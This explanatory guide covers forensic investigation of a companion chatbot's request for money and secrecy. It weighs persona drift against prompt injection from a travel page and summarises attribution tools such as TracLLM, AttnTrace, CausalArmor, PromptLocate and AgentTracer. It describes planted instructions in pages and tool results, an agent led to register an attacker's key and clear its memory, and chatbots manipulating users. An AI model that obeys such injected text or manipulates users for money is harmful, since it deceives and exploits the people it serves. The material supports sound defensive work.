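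Replies that the user rejected may be missing too. Many chatbots let a user discard a reply and generate another, and the saved conversation may contain only the one he kept. He can steer a character this way without typing anything. If a model would ask for money in one reply out of 20, a user who generates 14 has about an even chance of seeing at least one such request. If he kept that reply, the log would show only the request, which would seem to have no cause.

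### What to ask the provider for

Many of the missing records are, or once were, on a company's servers. The framework that Ezell and colleagues published in August 2025 is useful for deciding what to request. It groups the causes of an incident into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors, and links each group to the records that would reveal it.

System factors include the training data, the training method, the system prompt and the scaffolding, which is the software that connects the model to its tools and its user. A training artifact or an operator instruction counts as a system factor. The investigator should ask for the system prompt in use on the day of the incident, along with change logs for the model and the scaffolding. Logs from separate components are also worth requesting, since a filter may have flagged a web page that the model then read anyway.

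Contextual factors cover the task, the tools and the information the agent encountered, so they include both injected text and the user's own messages. Ezell and colleagues mainly ask for the complete input to the model, including pages, emails and memory. They also want developers to record each tool's state before, during and after its use, such as the contents of a shopping cart, and how the agent obtained its login details. If nobody admits to ordering a purchase, those two records could matter more than the conversation.

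Cognitive errors are failures to notice something, understand it, choose well or carry out a choice. The term describes behaviour and does not assume a humanlike mind. The records to request are reasoning traces and final outputs. One of the framework's examples is an agent that tries to manipulate a user into buying a product instead of finding one that suits them. The example doesn't identify the cause, which could be an operator's prompt, bad training or a planted page. Persona drift has no separate heading, and the nearest match is an agent that forgets its goal or gets distracted from it.

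EchoLeak was a vulnerability in Microsoft's Copilot that led it to follow an instruction hidden in an email. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from public information whether Copilot had mistaken the instruction for its user's request or had recognised it as malicious and complied anyway. To find out, they would have needed the email, the intermediate prompts and the model's reasoning.

Companies may not give an answer. Ezell and colleagues point out that they have little incentive to share findings about their own failures. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to report serious incidents. But a single request for 200 dollars is unlikely to count as serious, and the company that runs a companion app often didn't build the model. Insurers may eventually put more pressure on companies to disclose what happened. *Underwriting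 the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends that insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report before settling a major claim involving AI, and that governments make disclosure of severe incidents mandatory. These proposals are aimed more at businesses that deploy agents than at people who talk to companions.

### How long companies keep their logs

An investigator has to request records from a provider before the provider deletes them. In May 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it had detected a violation of its usage policies. These periods change, so an investigator should check the current one. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some customers agreements under which they stored nothing by default. If a companion app's operator has such an agreement, the operator's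 logs may be the only ones.

Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs for longer where an agent helps with financial decisions or can make purchases, even if nobody has reported a problem. This would suit cases like Mara's, but it is only a recommendation. A user should immediately ask the operator in writing to preserve the conversation, and should include the date, time and any conversation ID. OpenAI, for example, can use that ID to find the matching logs. A court can order a company to keep records it would otherwise delete, but the order can't restore records already deleted.

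The logs kept for the shortest time can be those on the owner's machine. When OpenClaw starts up, it deletes event logs that are more than 24 hours old. Someone who restarts the agent to see whether it will ask for money again may therefore erase the log of the first request. This would also remove one way to detect tampering, since a tool call that appears in the event log but not in the transcript suggests that someone altered the transcript.

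### Showing that a record is genuine

A screenshot is the quickest record to make, and it captures things a database may not, such as a payment button or a sales message in the character's voice. But it is easy to fake and leaves out anything not on the screen. A screen recording that scrolls through the whole conversation is harder to fake and gives more context, but it still contains only what the app shows.

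An account export is better where the product offers one. Kankanamge, McKenna and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Forensic Investigation of the ChatGPT Windows Application*, used ChatGPT's export function to get the conversations as HTML and JSON files. The HTML is easy to read, and comparing it with the JSON can reveal further timestamps and details of shared files. They also copied the computer's working memory before and after deleting the application. Text that ChatGPT had written was still there after the deletion, provided nobody had restarted the computer. Entries in the Windows registry, where the system stores its settings, survived a shutdown, but they are better evidence that someone used the application than of what it wrote.

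The researchers computed a hash of the evidence to show that nobody changed it later. A hash is a short string calculated from a file's contents, and changing even one character produces a different hash. Investigators record the hash when they collect the file, note everyone who handles it, and calculate the hash again before using the file in court. A matching hash shows that the file hasn't changed since collection, but not that it was complete or genuine before then. If a user deleted his own steering messages before investigators collected the file, the hash would still match.

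Records are more convincing when separately held copies agree. The phone's database, the account export and the operator's log should contain the same messages with the same timestamps, and a message that appears in only one of them needs explaining. Character.AI's servers also sent location data with conversations, including a city and coordinates, which could help confirm where a user was. Investigators should make all these copies before they question the chatbot, because new messages can change its memory.

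### When the company changes hands

TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* reported that Character.AI stores every exchange on its servers. Comeaux and colleagues found no conversations on the phone, so for most users the company's copy is the only one, and the company's bankruptcy can affect that evidence.

Character.ai filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and auctioned its assets on 1 December. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), it named a company called Smirks and Pangs as the winning bidder for the app, the brand and the AI models, at more than $32 million. The sale includes user information so that people can keep their accounts, characters and chat histories. The court has scheduled hearings on the sale for 7 and 8 December, and Character.ai expects to complete it around the end of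 the month.

The records include more than messages. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026) summarises a statement by California's attorney general, one of 42 who opposed the planned sale. According to this summary, the data cover more than 21 million US accounts and include IP addresses, a link from each chat to a user's profile, and risk scores for users the company had flagged. A dated risk score might show that the company noticed a problem before the user complained.

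It is less clear what the buyer must do with users' conversations. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found that the standard contract for bidders had no terms on handling them, so any duty would have to come from elsewhere, such as the court's order. A duty to delete old chats would protect users' privacy but could destroy evidence for future complaints. The buyer also receives the models, so it could keep a disputed reply but replace the model that wrote it.

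The sale does not transfer the accounts of users under 18 or the associated data. The company's sale announcement includes no plan for those records. A parent who wants to know why a character asked a child for money or secrecy should write to the company before the sale closes, ask it to preserve the conversation, and copy whatever the child's account still displays.

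## Reading the conversation log turn by turn

After gathering the records of Mara's evening, an investigator has to put them in a single sequence and trace each part of her request to its source. The need for money, the sum of 200 dollars and the idea of keeping it secret from a wife may have three different sources.

### Putting everything on one timeline

The messages in a conversation log may not form a single sequence. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied the logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. ChatGPT exports each conversation as a branching tree, with a new branch wherever the user regenerated a reply or edited an earlier message. The researchers kept one branch per conversation, normally the one that was current at the time of export, and left out entries that the export flags as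 hidden, which typically hold system, tool or context messages.

These choices suit a study of what people and chatbots wrote to each other, but an investigator should keep everything, because a discarded branch may contain replies the user rejected and a hidden entry may contain the text of a page.

Each memory entry belongs on the timeline at least twice, once when the software saved it and once for each session that loaded it. A page goes between the user's message that led to it and the reply that followed. Clocks also need checking, because a phone may record local time while the server uses another time zone, and an uncorrected difference could put a page after the reply it influenced.

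Here is a shortened timeline for Mara's case, with the first appearance of each element.

| Turn | Event | New element | Who introduced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | The app loads a memory, saved nine days earlier, that he likes Mara to be open about her feelings | Encouragement to confide | Unknown |
| 8 | He complains that his wife checks what he spends | A wife who watches the money | User |
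| 23 | He tells Mara that she is more real to him than most people | Mara as a person | User |
| 31 | Mara mentions that she has worries of her own | Mara's troubles | Model |
| 44 | He promises that whatever she confides will stay between them | Secrecy | User |
| 52 | He asks what a weekend at the coast costs, and the model opens a travel page | The price of something | User |
| 52 | Mara gives the price and adds that she could never afford it | Mara's lack of money | Model or page |
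| 57 | He asks whether she is in some kind of trouble | A reason to need help | User, by a question |
| 58 | Mara tells him that she owes 200 dollars | The debt and the sum | Model or page |
| 60 | Mara asks him for the money and tells him not to mention it to his wife | The request, and secrecy from the wife | Model or page |

The app kept the address of the travel page but not its text, and Mara never named an account for the money.

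### Who mentioned it first

To fill in the last column, the investigator searches backwards for each element of the request through everything the model had in its context, including memory entries and the character's description. The search has to cover synonyms as well as the exact words. The investigator should also record how each element came up, because a user can introduce an idea without stating it.

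Leading questions are the hardest case. When the husband asks at turn 57 whether Mara is in trouble, he offers her a story that she only has to accept. Moore and colleagues met the same problem with users who treated a chatbot as sentient. Under their coding rules, a question such as "Why do you feel angry?" implies that the chatbot has feelings. An investigator could adopt a similar rule and count "Are you short of money?" as the user introducing the need. People will still disagree about particular messages, as three trained readers did when they applied Moore and colleagues' code to 20 test messages and were unanimous on only 11.

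*The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) classifies a chatbot's role in harm by how far it initiated the harm and how directly it took part. The study collected 35,390 excerpts of conversations with Replika from Reddit and found harmful behaviour by the chatbot in 10,371 posts and excerpts. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) summarises the four roles: a perpetrator causes harm directly, an instigator encourages the user to cause it, a facilitator provides the means, and an enabler supports something harmful that the user began. Mara would be a perpetrator if she asked for the money unprompted. She would be an enabler if the husband had proposed deceiving his wife and Mara had agreed.

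None of the four roles distinguishes a chatbot that invents a plea from one that repeats a plea planted in a page, so a timeline needs to include outside text as a third possible source. The excerpts are also screenshots that users chose to post, so the first mention may have come well before the screenshot begins.

### Two readings of Mara's log

The request may have come from the conversation alone, through persona drift that the husband did a good deal to steer without meaning to. He had said that his wife watches his spending, promised secrecy, talked about prices and asked about trouble. Mara had already mentioned worries at turn 31, and once the subject was the cost of a holiday, a lack of money was an obvious worry for the character to have. Only the debt and the exact sum have no source in the chat, and models often make up such details.

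On the prompt injection reading, the travel page contained hidden text telling any AI that read it to plead for 200 dollars and keep the matter from the user's family. Mara first mentions lacking money in the first reply after the page. The eight turns before the request also fit this reading, since the planted instructions in the Bing Chat demonstration had the chatbot lead up to its question too. The husband's promise at turn 44 would then be a coincidence that helped the attacker.

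Persona drift and prompt injection can each explain every line in the table. Counting first mentions doesn't help, because the elements that could decide the matter are marked "model or page", meaning either could have introduced them. A named payee or the text of the page would have helped a great deal.

### Gradual or sudden

The investigator can at least measure whether the request built up slowly or began at the page. One simple method is to score each of Mara's replies from 0 to 3, where 0 means nothing relevant, 1 a mention of her troubles, 2 a mention of needing money and 3 a request for it. The size of the change at turn t is then

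jump at t = (average score of replies t to t + 4) − (average score of replies t − 5 to t − 1)

Suppose the five replies before the page average 0.4 and the five from turn 52 onwards average 1.6, a jump of 1.2. This means little until the investigator has calculated the jump at all the other turns with five replies on each side, which gives 51 values in total for a 60-turn conversation. If 1.2 is the largest, a page opened at one of those 51 turns at random would have had about a 2% chance of coinciding with it.

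But the husband opened the page when he asked about a price, and talk of prices could raise the score on its own. A better comparison is with other points where he brought up money. If his complaint at turn 8 about his wife checking his spending produced no such jump, the page becomes more suspicious, though he and Mara had also grown much closer by turn 52, which could also explain the difference.

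Whoever scores the replies should not know where in the log the page was opened, since people tend to see a change where they expect one. The speed of a change is not enough to identify its cause, because drift can be sudden, as the audit of ChatGPT found, and a planted instruction can tell the model to proceed gradually.

### Who keeps an idea going

Who keeps returning to an idea may matter more than who first mentions it. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, tried to separate the two using 390,447 messages, apparently from the same 19 people. They labelled each message by whether it endorsed a delusion, then fitted a statistical model in which every delusional message raises the odds of further ones, and this effect fades with each turn.

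Users' messages had a strong effect on the chatbot, but that effect halved within about half a chatbot turn. The effect of the chatbot's own earlier replies took about 2.5 of its turns to halve, and it accumulated because the replies came often. On average, the chatbot's earlier delusional replies roughly tripled the odds that its next reply would be delusional, while the user's messages raised those odds by about a quarter. The chatbot also influenced the user, and a version of the statistical model that left out this influence fitted the logs much worse.

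In Mara's case, this suggests recording who repeats each element as well as who introduces it. The husband introduces secrecy at turn 44, but if Mara then brings it up in six replies and he never mentions it again, it would be misleading to call the secrecy his idea.

Mehta and colleagues stress that their method shows only that one thing tends to precede another. Something outside the messages could cause both. For example, a persona stored in memory or a planted instruction that stayed in the context would push every reply in the same direction, and much of that influence would probably appear in the analysis as an effect of the chatbot's earlier replies.

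Moore and colleagues also found in these logs that after a user expressed romantic interest, the odds of the chatbot doing the same within the next three messages were 7.4 times the usual level, and the odds of it claiming or implying sentience were 3.9 times the usual level. Conversations also continued for more than twice as long after either side expressed romantic interest. The affection may have kept people talking, or people who already intended to talk for longer may have been more affectionate.

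Many of the users came from a support group for people harmed by chatbots, most of the identifiable chats were with GPT-4o, and the researchers left out logs without signs of delusion. We therefore can't use the study to estimate how often the same sort of exchange ends harmlessly.

### What a large sample adds

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025, rather than starting from complaints. A small model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on three risks: that the user would come away with false beliefs, hand moral judgements to the AI, or let it make personal decisions. Severe ratings were most common for false beliefs, at 0.076%, or about one conversation in 1,300.

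Most conversations where the risk was false belief escalated. Users looked for confirmation, Claude gave it, and they built on the answer. A slow build-up is therefore ordinary in these conversations and can be explained without planted text. When users handed over judgements or decisions, the most common pattern was stable, with people returning for the same kind of help. It is less clear which pattern a request for money should follow, since it involves both a belief (that Mara has debts) and a decision to pay.

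Sharma and colleagues measured these patterns from summaries rather than turn by turn. A model grouped similar conversations, summarized each group and then classified the summaries, which the researchers found were not always faithful to the conversations. They also looked at each conversation separately, so a persona that had developed over several conversations would seem to appear fully formed in the last one.

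In their data on user ratings, conversations with a moderate or severe risk received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Many people whose chatbot confirms a false belief are pleased with it, at least at the time, and will never complain or send their log to an investigator.

### Using a model as the coder

All three studies used a language model to label messages, since few people can read hundreds of thousands of them. Moore and colleagues had a Gemini model read each message with the three before it and score from 0 to 10 how well the message matched each of 28 descriptions. None of the 28 covers a request for money or secrecy, so an investigator would have to write and test new descriptions for those requests.

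The researchers checked the model against human readers on 560 messages, half of which the model had flagged. It agreed with the majority of three readers 77.9% of the time. Some of that agreement would happen by chance, so they also report Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Chance alone would give about 49% agreement here, so κ is 0.566. The human readers' agreement with one another was 0.613 on a related measure for three or more people. The model therefore agreed with people nearly as well as they agreed with each other, but its figure varied widely between codes. It was 0.90 for a chatbot's romantic interest and only 0.03 for its expressions of friendship, each based on just 20 messages.

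The kind of error matters more than the average, because a missed message is more serious than a false alarm. Of the 299 messages the model flagged, 116 were false alarms, and an investigator loses only the time it takes to read them. Among messages drawn at random, the model missed 6 of the 25 that most readers had marked. If it misses the husband's promise of secrecy at turn 44, the first flagged mention of secrecy is at turn 60, and the idea appears to be Mara's.

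A model that sees only three earlier messages also cannot determine whether an element is new. It can find candidates, but a person still has to search the log before the earliest candidate. Moore and colleagues recommend the tool only for broad statistics or as a filter before human reading. They read every message flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts, and confirmed 69 of the 81 flagged as suicidal and 82 of the 133 flagged as violent.

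Sharma and colleagues found that over 95% of their model's ratings were within one level of a human's. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a model that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe".

When a case may involve planted text, the coding model might follow that text while reading it. The model should have no tools, and what it reports about any page should be checked with an ordinary text search.

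### Looking for the same words in other accounts

If the operator cooperates, comparing Mara's log with other accounts could show whether persona drift or prompt injection explains it. Suppose 40 users' companions opened the same travel page that month and 6 of them (15%) then asked for money, compared with 8 of 4,000 companions (0.2%) that opened other travel pages. The page would then probably be the cause. Users in both groups were discussing what a trip would cost, so that topic alone wouldn't explain the difference.

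Outsiders usually have only complaints and public posts, so they have to search those for shared wording. A phrase is useful if it is rare in the chats of similar users who have no complaint. "Between us" probably occurs in half of all romantic chats. An odd pretext that is repeated word for word and asks for the same sum is much better evidence.

Lopez (2025), in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, could date a change in chatbot behavior but only suggest a cause. Lopez read hundreds, possibly thousands, of Reddit accounts whose owners believed they had awakened a hidden personality in a chatbot, usually ChatGPT. These personas wrote about spirals, recursion and consciousness and often used the same alchemical symbols. Lopez found almost none before January 2025 and a sharp rise at the start of April. Because the rise came before the flattering GPT-4o update later that month, Lopez suspects an update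 of 27 March instead.

A shared date like this suggests a training artifact, but the evidence is weaker than in the studies of logs. Lopez worked mostly from what people posted, found few transcripts, and reports no coding scheme or second reader. People may also post about an awakening days or weeks after it happened.

Lopez could not determine whether the personas' shared vocabulary spread by copying or arose separately. Some users were upset to find that others had published what they thought were their own insights, which suggests that they had not knowingly copied them. *Mind Viruses* (2026), a study of ideas that spread between AI agents, gives some support for separate origins. References to resonance, protocols and consciousness kept recurring in the self-spreading prompts that its researchers evolved, mostly with no connection to the idea being spread. The vocabulary may therefore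 be another attractor.

### Prompts that users copy from one another

Some of the personas spread by copying. In the few transcripts Lopez found, the user often began by pasting in a "seed", a short prompt that is supposed to awaken a persona. Lopez tried several on GPT-5, and about half the time they produced something similar. Users also keep "spores", longer files that define one persona so they can restore it in a new chat or on another company's model. Sharma and colleagues also found that some Claude users with strong attachments to the AI had "memory files" with names, anniversaries and a shared history.

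A pasted persona prompt can fit three of the causes at once. One participant in the study by Moore and colleagues asked a chatbot for a message that would preserve its personality despite the company's safeguards. The user pasted the chatbot's message into many later conversations and kept revising it. In each new log, the persona appears immediately in the user's own message, which is steering. But the text originally came from a chatbot that had probably already drifted. If the user had posted it online and a stranger had pasted it into a chat, the stranger's chatbot would be following instructions written by an outsider.

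When a user pastes in a prompt, whether it counts as an injection depends on what the user meant to authorise, and that can differ from line to line. Someone who pastes a prompt for a loving companion has asked for affection, but he may not have read as far as a ninth paragraph that tells the companion to test his devotion by asking for money. Lopez found one user and persona spreading seed prompts with explicit instructions to overwrite the reader's basic beliefs about the world, so a copied prompt can serve purposes that its next user does not share.

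A pasted prompt is often easy to spot in a log because it tends to be long, arrives in one piece, and doesn't sound like the user's other messages. The investigator can search for its sentences online and compare the date of the oldest public copy with the date the user first pasted it. If the husband had started Mara with a prompt that included a line about asking for a small sacrifice, the investigator would no longer need the travel page to explain the 200 dollars. Other people who had copied the same prompt would need a warning, whichever app they used.

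## Tracing a reply to the text that caused it

The timeline of Mara's conversation could not show whether her debt, the 200 dollars and the secrecy from the wife came from the model or from the travel page it opened at turn 52. Some methods try to settle such questions by calculation. Most use context traceback, which splits the context into passages and scores each by how much it contributed to a suspect reply. No method can score a missing page, so suppose the investigator has found an archived copy.

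### Removing passages and measuring the change

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, so an investigator can use it to calculate how probable an existing reply was. The reply stays fixed while the investigator changes the context. If Mara's request becomes far less probable without the travel page, the page contributed to it. (A full replay, in which the model writes new replies, is a different test.)

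Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *TracLLM*, compare several ways of doing this. One is to give the model a single passage and measure how probable the reply is with nothing else in the context. Another, leave-one-out, removes a single passage and keeps the rest:

leave-one-out score of T = P(reply | full context) − P(reply | context without T)

Both methods can miss passages that contributed to a reply. Suppose someone asks when the second season of *Andor* comes out. One passage contains the true date, and another contains an attacker's instruction to output that same date. Removing either passage hardly changes the answer, because the other is still there, so leave-one-out gives both a score near zero. Now suppose someone asks whether Alice is taller than Charlie. According to one passage, Alice is taller than Bob, and according to another, Bob is taller than Charlie. Neither passage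 supports the answer by itself, so testing each one alone misses both.

The Shapley value, a formula from game theory for sharing credit among players, avoids both problems. It adds the passages to an empty context one at a time and takes the rise in the reply's probability when T enters, averaged over every possible order:

Shapley value of T = average over all orders of [P(reply | earlier passages and T) − P(reply | earlier passages)]

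In an idealised case, exactly two passages matter and the reply's probability is always 0 or 1. Each of the two then gets these scores:

| Method | Either passage is enough | The reply needs both |
|---|---|---|
| Passage alone | 1 | 0 |
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value | ½ | ½ |

An investigator can use the Shapley value to find the passages in both situations, but not to tell the situations apart. To learn whether the travel page could have produced the plea by itself or only after an hour of intimate conversation, the investigator also needs the other two scores.

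Exact Shapley values are infeasible to compute for long contexts, since 200 passages have 2²⁰⁰ combinations. Even an estimate from 20 random orders took about 71 minutes per reply on long stories. TracLLM reached similar accuracy in 11 minutes by scoring groups of passages. It divides the context into at most ten groups, keeps the five with the highest scores, halves each of them, and repeats this until every group is a single passage. It also averages only the largest 20% of the rises, because a passage that completes an argument adds nothing until the rest is present. Finally, it runs the search with all three kinds of score and keeps each passage's highest result.

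For the main test, Wang and colleagues took 100 documents from each of three collections, with average lengths of about 10,600 to 18,400 words. They inserted an instruction to give a wrong answer at five random places in each document and cut the text into 100-word passages. The model was Llama 3.1 8B. Of the passages that TracLLM returned, 94% to 98% contained injected text. TracLLM found only 77% to 84% of all the passages with injected text, partly because it returns five passages per document, and an instruction that runs across two passages can bring the total above five.

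That test suited TracLLM because it returns five passages and there were at least five to find. When the researchers injected a single instruction, TracLLM usually found it (recall was 93%), but it still returned five passages, and only 24% of what it returned was injected text. In Mara's case, the passages that weren't injected could well be the husband's messages.

Asking the model which passages it used would be much quicker, but an attacker can interfere with the answer. In one test with planted false facts, 88% of the passages GPT-4o cited were planted. This fell to 50% when the planted text included the sentence "Do not cite this passage." An investigator who asks Mara why she wanted the money runs the same risk.

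### Comparing the user with the page

An investigator often has two suspects in mind, the user and an outsider. Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, compare them directly. Their software steps in when an agent is about to do something that could cause harm, such as sending a message or changing a file. It calculates

Δ(X) = [log P(action | context) − log P(action | context without X)] / length of the action in tokens

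where X is either the user's request or the result of one tool call, and a token is a word or part of a word. By default, the software flags a page if its score is higher than the user's. Suppose an agent has read a hotel page and now proposes to send someone 200 dollars. If the payment is just as probable without the user's request for a hotel, but far less probable without the page, the page is the likely cause. The software then has another model remove any instructions from the page, deletes the agent's reasoning since it read the page, and lets the agent choose again.

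Kim and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel and office tasks with 629 injection attempts, and on 115 shopping tasks in which the attacker adapts to the conversation. In the shopping tasks, attacks on an agent running Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 88.9% of the time without a defence and 3.7% with CausalArmor. With CausalArmor, the agent took 38% longer and its success on ordinary tasks fell from 73.6% to 71.0%. A trained classifier called PiGuard let through 5.6% of attacks but cut success on ordinary tasks to 55.1%.

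Commercial models often don't provide the probabilities this calculation needs, so Kim and colleagues computed the scores with a smaller open model, Gemma 3 12B. Stand-ins with more than 12 billion parameters stopped nearly all the attacks, while smaller ones missed more. Investigators who can't get the original model may therefore be able to use a stand-in, but a companion app may run on a model fine-tuned for romance, which could respond to the same page quite differently from a general one.

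CausalArmor was built to guard actions, not messages like Mara's request, but an investigator could still apply the formula to her words. However, the formula compares only the user's request and material from tools, so it would leave out Mara's own earlier replies as possible causes, and these may matter most in a case of persona drift.

### Reading the model's attention

As a model writes, it computes attention weights, which determine how much each earlier token influences the one it is processing. *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025), a later method by some of the same researchers, uses these weights to score passages. This is faster than removing passages, because the model already computes the weights.

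The obvious score is the average weight between a passage's tokens and the reply's tokens. It works only moderately well, for two reasons. Attention tends to collect on a few tokens, such as full stops, so an average over the whole passage dilutes it. And when several passages push towards the same reply, they divide the attention among themselves. AttnTrace therefore uses only the five tokens with the highest weights in each passage. It also draws a random 40% of the passages, scores them without the rest, and repeats this 30 times:

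score of T = (1/30) × the sum, over the draws that include T, of the mean weight of T's five strongest tokens

Competing passages are less likely to turn up together in a small draw, so each receives more of the attention when it does appear.

The TracLLM and AttnTrace papers share test data, which allows a direct comparison. These results are for questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, with five injected instructions per document:

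| Method | Returned passages that were injected | Injected passages found | Seconds per reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model cites its own sources | 22% | 17% | 2 |
| Leave-one-out | 17% | 13% | 192 |
| Shapley value, 5 random orders | 68% | 55% | 456 |
| Passage alone | 94% | 77% | 4 |
| TracLLM | 94% | 77% | 404 |
| AttnTrace | 99% | 81% | 22 |

Testing each passage alone took about a hundredth of the time TracLLM did and worked as well, because each injected instruction was sufficient by itself. But when an attack was split between two passages that worked only together, this method found 14% of those passages, while TracLLM found 95%. AttnTrace found 98% in the same kind of test.

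Investigators can read attention weights only from models they can run. For replies from closed models, the researchers gave the context and the reply to Llama 3.1 8B and used its attention instead. This method found 92% of the injected passages in tests with three injected instructions and replies from GPT-5. The researchers also tried it on an 18,350-word online research paper that contained a hidden instruction to AI reviewers. GPT-4o mini had strongly recommended accepting the paper. AttnTrace took 36 seconds to rank the passage containing the instruction first.

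### Looking for text that works as an instruction

*PromptLocate* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2025) looks for the injected words in a document already known to be contaminated, without using the reply.

Their method relies on a detector called DataSentinel, which prompts a language model to repeat a secret key and ignore the text that follows. If the key is missing from the output, something in the text has probably overridden that instruction, and the detector flags the text. DataSentinel normally checks whole documents, so Jia and colleagues trained it further on fragments.

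Suppose the travel page contains room prices, then an instruction telling AI assistants to plead for money, then an account number, then breakfast times. PromptLocate first splits the sentences into segments wherever the embeddings of two neighbouring words show that their meanings differ enough. It then finds the shortest opening stretch of the page that the detector flags. The detector doesn't flag the room prices alone, but it flags the stretch once the instruction is included, so PromptLocate marks the segment that triggered the flag. It removes that segment and repeats the search until the detector no longer flags the remaining text.

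The detector would probably miss the account number, which isn't an instruction. To find such material, PromptLocate examines the segments that follow each instruction and calculates

inconsistency = log P(later text | earlier text) − log P(later text | earlier text and suspect segments)

A positive result means the suspect segments make the later text less probable, as an account number in the middle of a hotel description might. PromptLocate marks the segments as injected if the detector also passes the text once they are removed.

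Jia and colleagues tested PromptLocate against seven attacks, using 4,900 contaminated samples for each. On average, 95% to 100% of the words it marked were injected, and it found a similar share of the injected words. Its results varied more on AgentDojo, where it found 73% of the injected words in simulated Slack workspaces and 96% in banking tasks. It took about 11 seconds per sample on a modest graphics card. Leave-one-out, Shapley values and testing segments alone all did much worse. Jia and colleagues attribute this partly to the difficulty of choosing a cut-off score, and partly to the scores being less informative when the model neither completed its own task nor carried out the attacker's.

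They also tested product reviews, mixing seven genuine reviews with three that together contained an injected instruction. PromptLocate wrongly flagged at most 1% of the genuine reviews and missed 2% to 4% of the planted ones. It did worse on long documents. When Wang and colleagues ran it on the Wikipedia documents from the AttnTrace tests, about 93% of the tokens it marked were harmless.

PromptLocate finds instructions, so it could easily miss a page that contains only a moving story about a woman in debt. A page can also contain an instruction that the model ignored, so if PromptLocate finds one on the travel page, the investigator still has to remove that instruction and measure whether Mara's request becomes less likely.

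### Rebuilding a chain of tool calls

*AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces an agent's actions. In its example, a user asks an agent to download some software and upload it to GitHub, a site for sharing code. The download page contains a planted instruction. Between steps of the real job, the agent registers the attacker's access key, reads the user's email, verifies an account and clears its working memory. An auditor may notice only the cleared memory. A passage score could link that action to the page, but it would not show that the attacker's key had been registered, and the user urgently needs to revoke that key.

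AgentTracer starts from the suspicious action and traces the log back to the user's last request. It uses a language model to identify, from the agent's recorded reasoning, which information led to each tool call. It then builds a graph whose points are the user's request and the items that tools returned or changed, such as pages and files. Each arrow is a tool call and runs from the information that led to the call to the resulting item.

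AgentTracer then works out what the request allowed. If the user asked the agent to send a report to an auditor, the agent is also allowed to find and open the report, but not to send it to anyone else. AgentTracer fills in these unstated permissions from a knowledge base covering 11 kinds of operation, including reading, deleting and sending. It marks a call as a deviation if the action, the target or a condition such as the amount conflicts with what the user authorised.

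Finally, it traces the deviations back from the suspicious action. If they lead to outside content, it reports an injection and identifies the injection point, the log line where that content entered the context. Otherwise, it does not report one, since the agent may simply have misunderstood. TracLLM and AttnTrace always return their highest-scoring passages, so they cannot report that they found no injection.

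Yao and colleagues tested AgentTracer on 600 logs of successful attacks, 300 each from the AgentDyn and InjecAgent collections. They mixed the attacks with five months of ordinary logs from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, containing 1,800 requests and 9,000 background tool calls. AgentTracer found the exact injection point in 94.17% of cases. Of the tool calls in the chains it rebuilt, 93.56% belonged to the attack (path precision), and it recovered 90.25% of the attack's calls.

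On a smaller sample of 100 attacks, it found 94% of the injection points. The best rival, AgentArmor, found 76%, and the general-purpose agents Codex and OpenClaw found 70% and 69% when they read the logs themselves. AgentArmor recovered slightly more of the attackers' calls, but nearly half the calls it returned were not part of an attack. The researchers report time and token use only in relative terms. Having a language model analyse the entire history, instead of working back from the suspicious action, took 31% more time and 51% more tokens, with about the same accuracy.

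AgentTracer does not cover Mara's plea for money, because it excludes attacks that lead to no tool call and her plea was only a reply. The one tool call in her log opened a travel page, after the husband had asked about prices. If Mara had used a payment tool to send the money herself, AgentTracer could have started its trace from that action.

Even then, it would need records that a companion app may not keep. It works best when the log contains the agent's reasoning, but providers of leading models often return only a summary. When Yao and colleagues replaced the graph with a simple chronological sequence of calls, which needs no reasoning records, accuracy on another 100 attacks fell from 91% to 74%. The method also assumes that nobody has altered the log, which is a strong assumption for files on a personal computer.

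Tracing may eventually help with text planted in a memory or persona file. AgentTracer found the injection point in more than 85% of 45 cases where an instruction stored in one session affected a later one. Yao and colleagues consider this sample too small for a general conclusion.

### A request that builds up over fifty turns

These tests mostly planted instructions in documents or tool results, and none used a long companion chat. Mara's request may have resulted from fifty turns of confiding and reassurance, in which case no single message explains much of it.

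Suppose, for simplicity, that contributions to the log probability add up. If each of 50 messages contributes 0.2, removing any one of them makes the request 18% less probable, while removing all 50 makes it about 22,000 times less probable. If the travel page contributes 3, perhaps only because it is full of prices, removing it makes the request 95% less probable. The page would then rank far above any single message, although the conversation as a whole contributed more than three times as much.

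Real messages also repeat one another. If the husband expressed affection 30 times, removing any one message would barely change the reply because the other 29 would have much the same effect, so each would score close to zero. Similar messages split the attention between them. Wang and colleagues prove an upper limit on the attention weight that any one of several similar tokens can receive. If 50 tokens were identical in the relevant respect, none could receive more than 2%. AttnTrace's random draws would not help much, since a draw of 40% would still include about 20 of 50 similar messages.

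Kim and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could in theory spread an instruction so thinly that no single piece stands out, though they think this would be hard in ordinary language. In a companion chat, influence can spread this way without anyone intending it.

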